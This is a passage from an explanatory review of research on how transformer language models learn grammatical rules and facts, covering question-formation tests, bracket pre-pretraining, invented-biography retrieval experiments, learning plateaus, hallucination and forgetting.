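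In the question test, the training data can include centre-embedded sentences only as sentences to copy, because a question formed from one would reveal the right rule. When Qin and colleagues removed them from the copied sentences too, none of 50 runs learned the tree rule. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the tree rule. The training questions were the same in both cases.

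Small changes to the training data had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded sentences with right-branching ones made the models considerably less likely to learn the tree rule. With 99% right-branching sentences and 1% centre-embedded ones, the models consistently learned the word-order rule. When trained only on right-branching sentences, they followed neither rule and scored about 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among the four auxiliaries.

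The tense test gave similar results. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs made the verb agree with the nearest noun after phrases like "the keys to the cabinet". When the proportion rose to 50%, most runs made it agree with the subject instead, even though every training example still fit both rules.

Qin and colleagues attribute this to what next-token prediction requires. In a right-branching sentence, the verb usually follows its subject closely, so nearby words are enough to predict it. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of any length may separate them, and a model that tracks the tree can handle all these cases the same way.

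Qin and colleagues also addressed a weakness in the question test. A model could correctly turn "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question by moving the first auxiliary that doesn't directly follow "that" or "who". This shortcut fails on "the zebra that the yak doesn't see does fly", where it would move "doesn't". They scored the two kinds of sentence separately, and models trained on centre-embedded sentences preferred the tree rule for both.

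### Why runs disagree

Two runs on the same data can learn different rules, because the random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. All 50 runs on the original question data had similar training losses, and all scored 0% on the test questions soon after the loss levelled off. Some runs' scores then rose to 100%, while others' swung up and down until the end of training.

Qin and colleagues measured the swings by the average change in test accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

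TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|

where T is the set of checkpoints. When they mixed the two kinds of sentence in various proportions, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. The unstable ones ended in between. Mixed data produced more unstable runs, and with some mixtures the stable runs split between the two rules. An average of 75% across several runs may therefore describe none of them. Accuracy on familiar sentence types doesn't reveal the difference either, since both rules give the right answers there.

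The variety of the sentences also matters. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded sentences for copying at 50,000 but varied the number of different parse trees among them. With fewer than five trees, training was stable, but the models applied the tree rule only to sentences resembling those they had seen. Between about five and 20, accuracy was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the tree rule.

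More examples of the same kind also weren't enough in a related experiment. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) uses a task in which phrases like "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Adding 60% more sentences of the existing types left accuracy at about 2%. The paper argues that the training data needs more types of phrase.

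### A preference for hierarchy or a preference for simplicity?

Ahuja and colleagues argue that language models choose the tree rule when it belongs to the simplest grammar for the whole training set. They tested this on a simpler agreement task by comparing grammars G with Bayes' rule, where D is the data:

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) p(G)

The prior p(G) is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the likelihood p(D | G) is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. With logarithms, the two simply add up:

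| Grammar | Log prior, 120 sentence types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, verb agrees with subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Left to right, verb agrees with nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of all the sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

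With 120 sentence types, the word-order grammar fits slightly better than the context-free grammar but needs many more rules, so the context-free grammar has the better balance of fit and simplicity. With only 12 types, the grammar with no structure has the best balance. The behavior of transformers trained on the two datasets was consistent with this. Those trained on 120 types made the main verb agree with the subject nearly 100% of the time, while those trained on 12 did so about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

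Qin and colleagues object that this account doesn't explain why the tree rule appears so late or why training runs differ in the rule they learn. The account also seems incomplete as a description of training, because its calculation counts each sentence type once, however common it is. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, raising the proportion of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 50% was enough to change the rule that most models learned.

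The same transformer learned the word-order rule in every run on one mixture of sentences and mostly the tree rule on another, so the evidence doesn't support a preference for hierarchy that is independent of the data. But models trained on identical examples also learned different rules when the training objective changed, and sometimes when only the seed changed. The best-supported view is that predicting whole sentences makes a model sensitive to evidence of hierarchy anywhere in its data, including in sentences unrelated to questions.

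Models trained on natural text probably learn the tree rule more easily. The web presumably contains many questions that fit only that rule, and in the experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, a modest share of such examples removed both the delay and the instability. They also cite work by Mueller and Linzen in which transformers trained first on Wikipedia or on speech to children later applied the tree rule in the question test, with far less data needed when the training text was speech to children.

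### Training on brackets before English

If the sentences a model is trained to copy can change how it forms questions, training it on an artificial language might change how it learns English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models briefly on formal languages, a step they call pre-pretraining, and then on web text. They expected the best results from formal languages that have hierarchical structure and that transformers can learn in a way that generalizes to longer strings than those in training.

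Their candidates included the Dyck language with 64 bracket types and a variant called Shuffle Dyck. In the variant, every bracket still needs a partner, but pairs of different types may cross, as in "([)]". These are the results for a model with 160 million parameters after 10,000 steps on web text, with the best amount of pre-pretraining for each formal language:

| Material before the web text | Final loss | Text steps saved per step |
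|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | – |
| Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 7.15 |
| Dyck | 3.743 | 3.57 |
| Strings followed by a copy of themselves | 3.792 | −0.25 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | −5.97 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 6.65 |

The losses vary by about 0.015 between runs. A model with a billion parameters reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, as it did after 1.63 billion without them, a saving of 33%.

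The last row of the table makes the smaller experiment less impressive. Each step of training on extra web text saved nearly seven steps, whereas simply training for longer would have saved about one. Hu and colleagues note that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, warms up again at the start of the second phase, so much of the saving may come from training in two phases. The content of the first phase still matters, since random strings made the model worse. The brackets raised accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences from 71.0% to 71.8%, and the extra web text did not. But the gain from the brackets is smaller than the 1.1-point variation among models trained without a first phase.

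Hu and colleagues tested whether the model reuses what it learned from brackets. After the Shuffle Dyck phase, they used pruning to find the half of its attention heads that best preserved its performance on brackets. They trained the full model on web text, then switched off the other half. The model did better on English this way than when they kept a random half or the half that pruning had removed.

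This is causal evidence that the heads used for brackets remain important for English, but it doesn't show that they do the same job in both. Any head that learned something useful early might stay important, whether or not it tracks nested phrases. Comparing these heads with ones selected in the same way after a first phase of training on web text would help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear whether tree structure is responsible for the benefit. To predict Shuffle Dyck, a model has to track which types of bracket are still open, but not the order in which they opened. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) classifies Shuffle Dyck's dependencies as flat and ordinary Dyck's as nested. Hu and colleagues did show that the pairing of brackets matters, because strings that imitated only the frequencies of single tokens, token pairs or token triples helped less. The model may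 mainly be learning to connect distant tokens, which is useful for English whether or not the model uses trees.

Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the benefit. The tests by Stern and colleagues described in the first section bear directly on this method because they used bracket strings from Hu and colleagues' released generator, with the 128 bracket types that had worked best. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* tests English and five other European languages and concludes that the method doesn't always help. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) finds that a benefit persists in larger models but doesn't attribute it to better grammar. In one category of its grammar tests, Shuffle Dyck raised the score by 12.5 points with web text from one corpus and lowered it by 1.3 points with web text from another.

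## Invented biographies: memorised but not retrievable

In the experiments on English questions, the training sentences largely decided which rule a model learned. The way a text presents a fact can also decide whether a model can use that fact later. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023, published at ICML in 2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people until the models could recite them almost perfectly, then fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people. The models failed nearly all questions about the other people if they had seen only one biography of each person, but answered almost all of them correctly if they had seen five varied ones.

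### The people and the questions

The main dataset, bioS, describes 100,000 people. The generator gives each person a unique three-part name and draws five attributes independently: a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors (main subjects of study) and one of 263 employers. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the location of the employer's headquarters.

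A biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and the generator picks each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger's birth city appears in the sentence "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." The corresponding question is "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" An answer counts as correct only if it matches "Princeton, NJ" exactly. All the questions give the person's name and ask for an attribute.

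In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only at the beginning. A second dataset, bioR, is closer to natural text. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the same facts to Llama, a language model from Meta, and had it write a short biography of each person. Llama varied the order of the facts and added details such as hobbies and job titles.

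The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on all the bioS biographies, making about 540 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

### One biography is not enough

After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly, averaged over the six attributes. This average overstates how well it retrieved facts in general, because 5.5 of the 9.7 points come from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. Always answering "New York" for the work city would add another 2.3 points, since 13.7% of the employers have their headquarters there, and would leave about 1.9 points for the other four attributes.

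A lack of capacity can't explain the failure. One person's attributes amount to about 47 bits, and Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a model with 682 million parameters, about 6,800 per person. It failed too, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the model became almost perfect on questions about the people in the fine-tuning data but still failed on everyone else. Changing a model's weights can damage what it learned before, but such forgetting is not the main cause of this failure. LoRA limits forgetting by freezing the original weights and training only small additions to them, yet it raised test accuracy only slightly.

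The fixed order of the sentences doesn't fully explain the low accuracy either. Accuracy was about 10% with one bioR biography per person, even though the order of the facts varied between people.

### Rewording and reordering

Text on the web often repeats a fact in different words and next to different information. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this with knowledge augmentation, which presents the same facts in several wordings or sentence orders during pretraining. They kept the training length fixed, so a person with five biographies appeared about as often as a person with one, but each version appeared only about a fifth as often. These are the average accuracies on the bioS test questions:

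| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Reordering helped more than rewording, and the two together worked best. The researchers mention only briefly that translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

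The likely reason is that one biography gives the model several ways to predict the same word. Suppose the text before "Meta Platforms" in Anya's biography is always the same. The model can predict her employer from her name, but also from her birth date and birth city, which together identify more than 99% of the people in the dataset. Either method reduces the training loss, but only the first works when a question gives just her name.

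When Anya's biographies differ in wording and order, the text before her employer varies, and only her name is always there. With a single biography in random order, the text before each attribute is still the same on every pass. Accuracy is even lower than with a single biography in the standard order, probably because the birth date no longer always follows the name directly.

### Where the facts become readable

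Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with position-based probes. They froze the pretrained model, gave it biographies, and saved the last layer's hidden states at the token just before each of the six attributes. In "was born on October 2", for example, this token is "on". At each of these positions, they trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes, including those that come later in the text. They call the probes "nearly linear" because they also allowed a small adjustment to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

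The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of predicting the first token of the employer's name. All these biographies have the standard sentence order, and always guessing the most common token would score 1.5%:

| Biographies of each person | Just before birth city | Just before university | Just before major | Just before employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 99.5 |
| One, repeating the full name in each sentence | 53.1 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 99.3 |
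| Two wordings | 3.8 | 8.4 | 34.6 | 99.3 |
| Two wordings, repeating the full name | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |

The last column is high for every model because the employer's name is the next thing the model has to predict. The other columns show whether the model has the information earlier. With one biography per person, it doesn't, even though the person's name has already appeared. When Allen-Zhu and Li used five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes with at least 99.8% accuracy at the first position, before the text had stated any of them.

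Another dataset tested whether models link attributes to each other. In these biographies, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city, but the order of the three pairs varied. The probes predicted the birth city much better if the birth date had already appeared, and the major much better if the university had. The generator had chosen these attributes independently, so the model must have memorised the connection for each person. More varied biographies weakened these links but did not remove them.

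The employer and the work city are a different case because the employer does determine the work city. A model can store the headquarters of 263 companies more easily than the work cities of 100,000 people. But a question about Anya's work city doesn't mention her employer, Meta, and work city had the lowest accuracy of any attribute after fine-tuning in the bioS experiments.

These probes still depend on the text of the biography, so Allen-Zhu and Li also used query-based probes, whose input was only a person's full name between a start token and an end token. A linear classifier predicted each attribute from the last layer's hidden state at the end token, again with a small adjustment to the input vectors. Across the pretrained models, the probes' accuracy closely matched the models' accuracy on test questions after fine-tuning.

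Some agreement between the two tests is expected, since both train on some people and require the model to get from a new person's name to an attribute. But the probes rule out question wording and exact-match scoring as explanations for the low accuracy, because they don't use questions and can fail even when they have to predict only the first token of the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning can make a model retrieve an attribute only if pretraining has stored it almost entirely with the name. Little else changed between the datasets, so comparing them gives good causal evidence that varied biographies make facts easier to retrieve, but the evidence about storage is correlational. A more direct test would be to put another person's name at the beginning of Anya's biography and see whose employer the model writes. If it still writes "Meta Platforms", it is relying on the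 other facts in the text.

### How other people's facts help

When the model had seen only one biography per person, fine-tuning it on questions after pretraining did not make the facts retrievable. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, in which the model trains from the beginning on everyone's biographies together with questions about half of the people. Still with only one biography per person, this model answered questions about the other half with 86.6% accuracy on bioS and 77.7% on bioR.

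The order in which the accuracies rose suggests why. The model first learned to answer the questions in its training data. It then got better at predicting the attributes in those same people's biographies, and later in everyone else's. Finally, it learned to answer questions about the people for whom it had seen only biographies. A question gives the model only a name from which to predict the attribute, so the questions probably taught it to attach attributes to names, which it then did with the remaining biographies. The researchers compare this to studying to pass the test.

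Questions made up 80% of the training tokens in this experiment, and accuracy was lower with a smaller share, especially when the biographies were not varied. Real training data is very different. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that only 2% of Llama's training data came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Training on mixed formats can make facts retrievable and still be an inefficient way to learn them. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models on biographies and questions about the same facts. For comparison, they trained a model with a separate set of tokens for each format, so that "Princeton" in a biography and "Princeton" in an answer were unrelated symbols. The ordinary model did worse, so the two formats interfered with each other instead of helping the model learn the shared facts.

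Training on varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reordered biographies, to 100,000 ordinary people with one biography each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities and tested it on the ordinary people. Accuracy on bioS rose from 4.4% without the celebrities to 86.8% with them, and on bioR from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes could now also read the ordinary people's attributes at their names.

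This celebrity effect depends on the format of the biographies. The improvement was smaller when the ordinary people's biographies kept a fixed sentence order while the celebrities' varied, or when only the ordinary people's biographies repeated the full name. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead of celebrity biographies did not solve the problem. Variety therefore seems to help mainly with other texts of a similar kind. On the web, biographies of well-documented scientists might help a model retrieve facts about obscure ones if the biographies look alike.

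### Models that fill in missing words

A model that reads in both directions might avoid the problem, since it doesn't depend on which attribute comes first. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li changed GPT-2 so that every token could attend to every other token, and trained it like BERT to fill in missing words. They trained this model for nearly twice as many steps as the original and, for each question, gave it the number of tokens in the answer.

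The model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, whether the researchers used fine-tuning or mixed training. They attribute this to the words around a hidden word. Training selects 15% of words for prediction and hides most of them. If it hides "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the state abbreviation is usually still visible, so the model learns to use that clue instead of the person's name. The month, day and year of a birth date are independent of each other, and many majors are single words, so these attributes offer no such clue.

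The result does not hold for every model that learns by filling in missing text. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, compared left-to-right models with masked diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in hidden tokens. After fine-tuning on texts with new facts, only the left-to-right models needed paraphrases of those texts to answer questions accurately.

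Pan and colleagues then gave left-to-right models a text with parts hidden and trained them to write out the original. These models no longer needed paraphrases either. A possible reason this works better than BERT's method is the amount of text hidden. Diffusion models usually train on texts missing anywhere from a few tokens to nearly all of them, so they often have to predict a city without seeing the state.

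### When variety helps, and when it slows learning

How much varied text helps depends on the circumstances. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this in *Facts in Stats*, using sequences much simpler than biographies. Each 50-token sequence contains one fact, a pair of tokens that always go together, and a random process produces the other tokens. The ten templates can differ in where the two fact tokens appear, in the statistical pattern of the other tokens, or in both. During training, each of the 100 facts appears in only some of the templates, and the test pairs it with the others.

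In every condition, small four-layer transformers eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates, but they took longer if each fact had appeared in more templates. When the positions of the fact tokens varied between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed on unfamiliar combinations of fact and template, and further training did not help. When the positions were fixed, these models learned only slightly more slowly than those that had seen each fact in more templates.

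The best amount of variety also depended on the length of training. After 3,000 steps, an intermediate amount gave the highest accuracy on unfamiliar combinations. By 16,000 steps, models trained on highly varied data had caught up. With a limited training budget, using too many paraphrases could therefore reduce accuracy, as could using too few.

Behnia and colleagues also investigated why low variety led to failure. They copied parts of a network trained on varied data into a new network, then trained the rest on data with little variety. Copying both the input embeddings and the final output matrix restored factual recall, but copying the output matrix alone did not. The network could therefore generalise, but ordinary training on such data did not find suitable weights.

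This test is easier than the one with biographies because the model has already been trained on each test template with other facts, whereas a model pretrained only on biographies has had no training on questions. The setup is closer to the celebrity experiment, in which the variety comes from other people's biographies.

### Models that have already read the web

The biography experiments differ from ordinary training. The models start with random weights and train only on the same short texts, repeated hundreds of times. The attributes are assigned at random, whereas a real person's name may suggest where they were born. This keeps the models from guessing well, but it also makes the data less like natural text.

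Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, ran a similar test with Llama-2 models that had already trained on a large general corpus. They trained these models further on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which the original training data did not cover, and tested them on questions about those articles. Any fine-tuning questions came from other articles. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

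| Condition | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| After training on the articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| After training on the articles, then on questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| After training on articles and questions mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Original model, with the article included in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Allen-Zhu and Li cite this study as confirming their results for a pretrained model. Jiang and colleagues also point out a difference, because training on articles and then on questions did work to some extent. They think Llama-2 had already learned from its varied training data to retrieve facts in response to questions. The results fit both descriptions. One presentation of a fact was enough for the model to answer some questions, but far fewer than it could answer when given the article, and mixing questions with articles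 helped. The 70-billion-parameter model did even better, reaching 62.7%, when it trained on questions first and then on questions and articles together.

The gap between reciting and answering also exists in more recent models. Howe and Wingate cite a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues in which frontier models correctly completed many facts in a Wikipedia-like passage but failed to give the same facts when asked a question.

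However, a model can sometimes use a fact it has read in only one form. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) further trained pretrained models on invented facts such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new token that replaces the words for the relationship. They then fine-tuned the models on a meaningful question about some of these facts, such as who Gene Finley's mother is.

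In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model memorised 100 invented facts about authors. After fine-tuning on one question about one of these facts, it could answer the same question about all of them, and it answered 76% correctly when the question was reworded. Accuracy also rose with more passes over the facts during memorisation. With fine-tuning on 50 of the facts, the model answered 35% of the reworded questions correctly after three passes and 98% after 20.

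These results contradict the broad claim that rote memorisation prevents retrieval, but they fit the explanation based on names. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the name distinguishes this fact from others about the same relation, so the model cannot rely on a birth date or university instead. Similarly, the birth date comes directly after the name in the basic biographies, and the models retrieved it better than any other attribute.

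### Storing a fact and responding to a request

A model may also fail because it has not learned to respond to a particular kind of request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated this problem from storage by training two copies of a pretrained model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy trained on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, given only in statements like "The capital of A is B." The other trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies trained on the same 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

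Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form that was in neither copy's training data, the copy trained only on statements never gave the right answer, while the other did 97.7% of the time. The first stage still helped when its facts were wrong or about another subject. Accuracy was 64% when the earlier capitals were wrong and 90% when the earlier facts were about currencies.

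Jang and colleagues then took the model that failed and replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the state from a request that worked. Accuracy on the list form rose from 0% to 96.3%. Inserting a random vector of the same length had no such effect, and neither did replacing the hidden state at the country's name. The model had stored the capital, but the list form did not produce the state needed to retrieve it.

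The same state also matters during training. While the model was learning the new facts, the researchers shifted this state towards the one produced by a different form of request. When tested later without intervention, the model correctly answered "The capital of X:", a form it had never seen, 94.3% of the time, compared with about 2% after ordinary training.

This is stronger evidence about mechanism than the biography study provides, and it shows that storing a fact with a name is not always enough. It doesn't replace the earlier explanation, because the two experiments test different failures. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on the same questions about 50,000 other people. If the models still couldn't answer, the way they had stored the facts is a more likely reason than unfamiliarity with the questions. Storage was less of a problem in the sentences about capitals because only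 the country's name identified the fact.

Training a model on some forms of request does not prepare it for all others. After training on five forms, the model in Jang and colleagues' experiment completed "X's capital is" correctly only 16.5% of the time, up from 3.9%. Retrieval depended heavily on the last few words before the answer. Ending the list request with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy from almost zero to about 95% for the model trained only on statements.

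## How a model acquires facts during training

The biography experiments above mostly tested models after training had ended. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how well transformers predicted each person's attributes throughout training on similar biographies. The models went through three phases. They first learned which values each attribute can have and how common each value is. Then they made almost no progress for a long time. In the last phase, they learned which values belong to which person.

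### Why the loss stops where it does

Suppose there are 200 equally likely birth cities, and a model has learned this but nothing about individuals. It gives each city a probability of 1/200, so its loss is ln 200, or 5.3 nats, whichever city turns out to be right. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If attribute a has K_a equally likely values, the average loss over A attributes is

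L = (1/A) Σ ln K_a.

During the plateau, the loss stays at the entropy of the attributes, which is about 6.8 nats per attribute for the lists of values that Zucchet and colleagues used. A model can get below this level only by connecting values with names.

The length of the plateau is almost proportional to the number of people. By the time it ends, the model has therefore seen each person roughly as many times in a large population as in a small one.

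### What changes during the plateau

To predict Anya Forger's birth city, a model has to combine the tokens of her name and bring the result to the position just before the city. Attention does this, but the loss doesn't show whether it is improving. Zucchet and colleagues measured its progress with a form of activation patching. They took the attention patterns of a reference model at some point in its training, imposed them on a second model, and trained the rest of that model. The second model learned the facts better when the patterns came from later in the plateau, so the reference model had been building the attention circuit for recall while its loss barely moved.

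This is causal evidence that the patterns help, but it doesn't explain why they take so long to form. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, offer an explanation based on a one-layer transformer. For each token s, the model has an attention strength z_s and, for every possible answer o, a number y_(o,s) that measures how strongly s supports o. When s appears in the text, training changes these numbers at the rates

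dy_(o,s)/dt = η_Y z_s g_o

dz_s/dt = η_Z Σ_o g_o y_(o,s),

where the two η are learning rates, and g_o is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, minus the probability the model gave that answer. Each rate is multiplied by the other quantity. If a token gets little attention, the model learns slowly what it implies, and while the model has learned little about a token, it has little reason to attend to it. Both numbers grow slowly from small starting values and then take off.

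Words in the sentence templates appear in many people's biographies, so the model learns from them first. It can use them to predict that a birth city comes next, but not which city. The tokens of a particular name are much rarer, which would also explain why a larger population lengthens the plateau. Wang and colleagues observed a plateau in Pythia-160M, a small public model design with many layers. During the plateau, the model's answers to a given template were more alike than at the end of training, as one would expect if it was relying mainly on the template. The equations leave out feed-forward layers and the combining of several tokens into one name, so they can't predict how long a real model's plateau will last.

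### Seeing some people more often than others

In natural text, a few people are mentioned very often and most are rarely mentioned. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by choosing the person ranked i with probability proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0, everyone appears equally often. At α = 1, with 100,000 people, the top 1,000 account for about 62% of the biographies, and the lowest-ranked person appears about one-twelfth as often as at α = 0.

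Uneven exposure shortened the plateau. The most common people appear often enough for the model to start connecting names with attributes, and it can then use the same attention circuit for everyone else. But the rarest people take longer to appear often enough for the model to learn about them. When training is limited, a moderate imbalance therefore works better than equal exposure or an extreme imbalance.

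A training schedule can provide the benefit without the lasting drawback. Zucchet and colleagues trained the model first on a small group of people, which gets it through the plateau quickly, and then on the whole population. In the celebrity effect seen in the bioS experiments, facts about some people also make facts about others easier to learn or retrieve, but that benefit came from more varied biographies.

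In a talk on the study, Zucchet and colleagues suggest that varying the diversity of the data during training might be a powerful tool, and that large language models may learn factual recall sooner because internet data is skewed. They also say the model forgets data it sees early, during the plateau. If so, a developer with a small supply of high-quality factual text should probably save it for later in training.

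### Confident answers about unknown people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who weren't in the training data. The models had no information about these people, so the best they could do was still to predict each attribute value according to its overall frequency. During the plateau, they did roughly this. Once they began to recall facts about familiar people, they also began to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar ones. This is a simple form of hallucination, and it arises even though every statement in the training data is true.

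It makes the model's predictions about new people worse than they were before it had learned anyone's attributes. Suppose it now gives one of the 200 cities a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the others. For an unknown person, the expected loss is

−(1/200) ln 0.9 − (199/200) ln(0.1/199) ≈ 7.6 nats,

compared with 5.3 for even guessing.

Training doesn't correct this because every name in the data comes with an attribute that the model can learn, so a confident prediction eventually lowers the loss for all of them. The training data contains no names for which the model should fall back on the attribute frequencies. A new name still produces a hidden state, and the weights that map familiar names to cities will map this one to a city too, unless the network also develops features that indicate whether a name is familiar.

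Unlike the experiment's data, real training data always contains people whom the model has seen too rarely to learn about, and confident guesses about them raise the loss. This should discourage some of the overconfidence, so the experiment is more useful for explaining how hallucination can begin than for predicting how common it will be in a large model.

### New facts overwrite old ones

A model that has learned about one population already has the circuit for recall, and it learns new people faster than an untrained model would, as Wang and colleagues confirmed. But when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed early. A feed-forward layer uses the same weights for many facts, so an update that fits one new name also changes the output for old names. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced this damage in a toy model, a small feed-forward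 network that stores associations, which suggests that the damage comes from how these layers store facts and doesn't require attention to change.

Wang and colleagues measured the loss on a larger scale. They trained models on five biographies of each of 100,000 people, then on biographies of 20,000 new people, and stopped once the models had learned the new facts. Pythia-160M's accuracy on the original people's attributes fell from 94.7% to 9.1% for the first token and from 81.3% to 1.2% for the complete attribute. First-token accuracy overstates how much the model remembers, because the first token of a birth date is the month, which a guess gets right one time in 12.

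In their theory, the distance between the current weights and the best weights for the new data shrinks by a factor at every step. The starting point matters less and less, so after enough training the new data alone determines where the model ends up. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why a common remedy fails. Elastic Weight Consolidation adds a penalty to the loss,

(k/2) Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

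where θ_i* is the old value of weight i and ω_i estimates how much that weight matters to what the model learned before. In their analysis, the penalty changes how fast the model forgets but not how much it forgets in the end.

That conclusion is less general than it sounds. A penalty of this kind normally moves the minimum of the loss, and Wang and colleagues' equation includes a term for that shift. They dismiss the term because it would preserve old knowledge about a token only if every number attached to the token were important, which they consider unrealistic when a model stores many facts. Their experiments support the conclusion for this particular penalty. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model design with about half a billion parameters, first-token accuracy on old facts was 25% without the penalty and between 13% and 23% with it. The penalty also lowered accuracy on complete new attributes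 from 65% to 40% or less.

### Replaying old data

The other common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. In the theory, this does change the solution that training converges to. If a share α of the data is new, the best prediction from a token is α times the pattern in the new data plus (1 − α) times the pattern in the old, so the model is still trained to predict the old facts.

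These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 10% replay wherever the table mentions it. In every case the model reached about 95% first-token accuracy on the new people:

| Training data for the second stage | Old facts, first token | Old facts, complete attribute |
|---|---|---|
| (before the second stage) | 95.1% | 83.4% |
| New biographies only | 25.2% | 5.1% |
| Plus one old biography of every old person | 94.2% | 78.1% |
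| Plus two old biographies of half the old people | 82.8% | 59.7% |
| Plus text generated by the old model (LAMOL) | 62.6% | 40.5% |
| Plus text generated by the old model (STOC) | 64.7% | 44.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the third and fourth rows that replay data should cover as many facts as possible. The fourth row also shows, though they don't discuss it, that replaying facts about some people protected facts about others. Average first-token accuracy was 82.8%, so even if the model was perfect on the half of the people whose biographies it saw again, it must have scored at least 66% on the other half, compared with 25% without replay. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore cannot have been the loss of individual facts. The new training may have disturbed something that all the facts depend on, such as how the network processes names, which a sample of old biographies would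 be enough to preserve.

Zucchet and colleagues found that replay helped only partly. The two studies used different models and schedules. Wang and colleagues also stopped training as soon as the model had learned the new facts, and they kept the learning rate at or below a twentieth of the first stage's peak. Stopping early and using a low learning rate both limit the damage, so the results need not conflict.

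Developers who adapt someone else's model usually don't have its training data, so the last two rows of the table test a substitute in which the old model writes the replay text itself. An earlier method, LAMOL, prompts the model with special tokens, while Wang and colleagues' method, STOC, uses the snippets of the new text that received the most attention. With Pythia-160M, when half the data was replay, STOC scored 56% and LAMOL 21%. The advantage was much smaller for publicly released models that had already trained on natural text. On one set of factual questions, Qwen's accuracy on old knowledge was 34.6% with no replay and 37.5% with either method.

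### Invented facts in a real training run

Natural pretraining never switches completely from one set of facts to another, so forgetting may work differently there. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using OLMo, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training from checkpoints at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, into the ordinary data. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

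Chang and colleagues found that each exposure to a fact immediately raised the log probability of the right answer, which then fell until the next exposure. The gain was largest for the exact sentence the model had seen, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. The model can answer with a fact only after enough of these small gains have accumulated.

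To measure forgetting, they calculated R, the fraction of the total gain that remained t steps after its peak. Between two times t₁ and t₂, it fell by about

a log(t₂/t₁),

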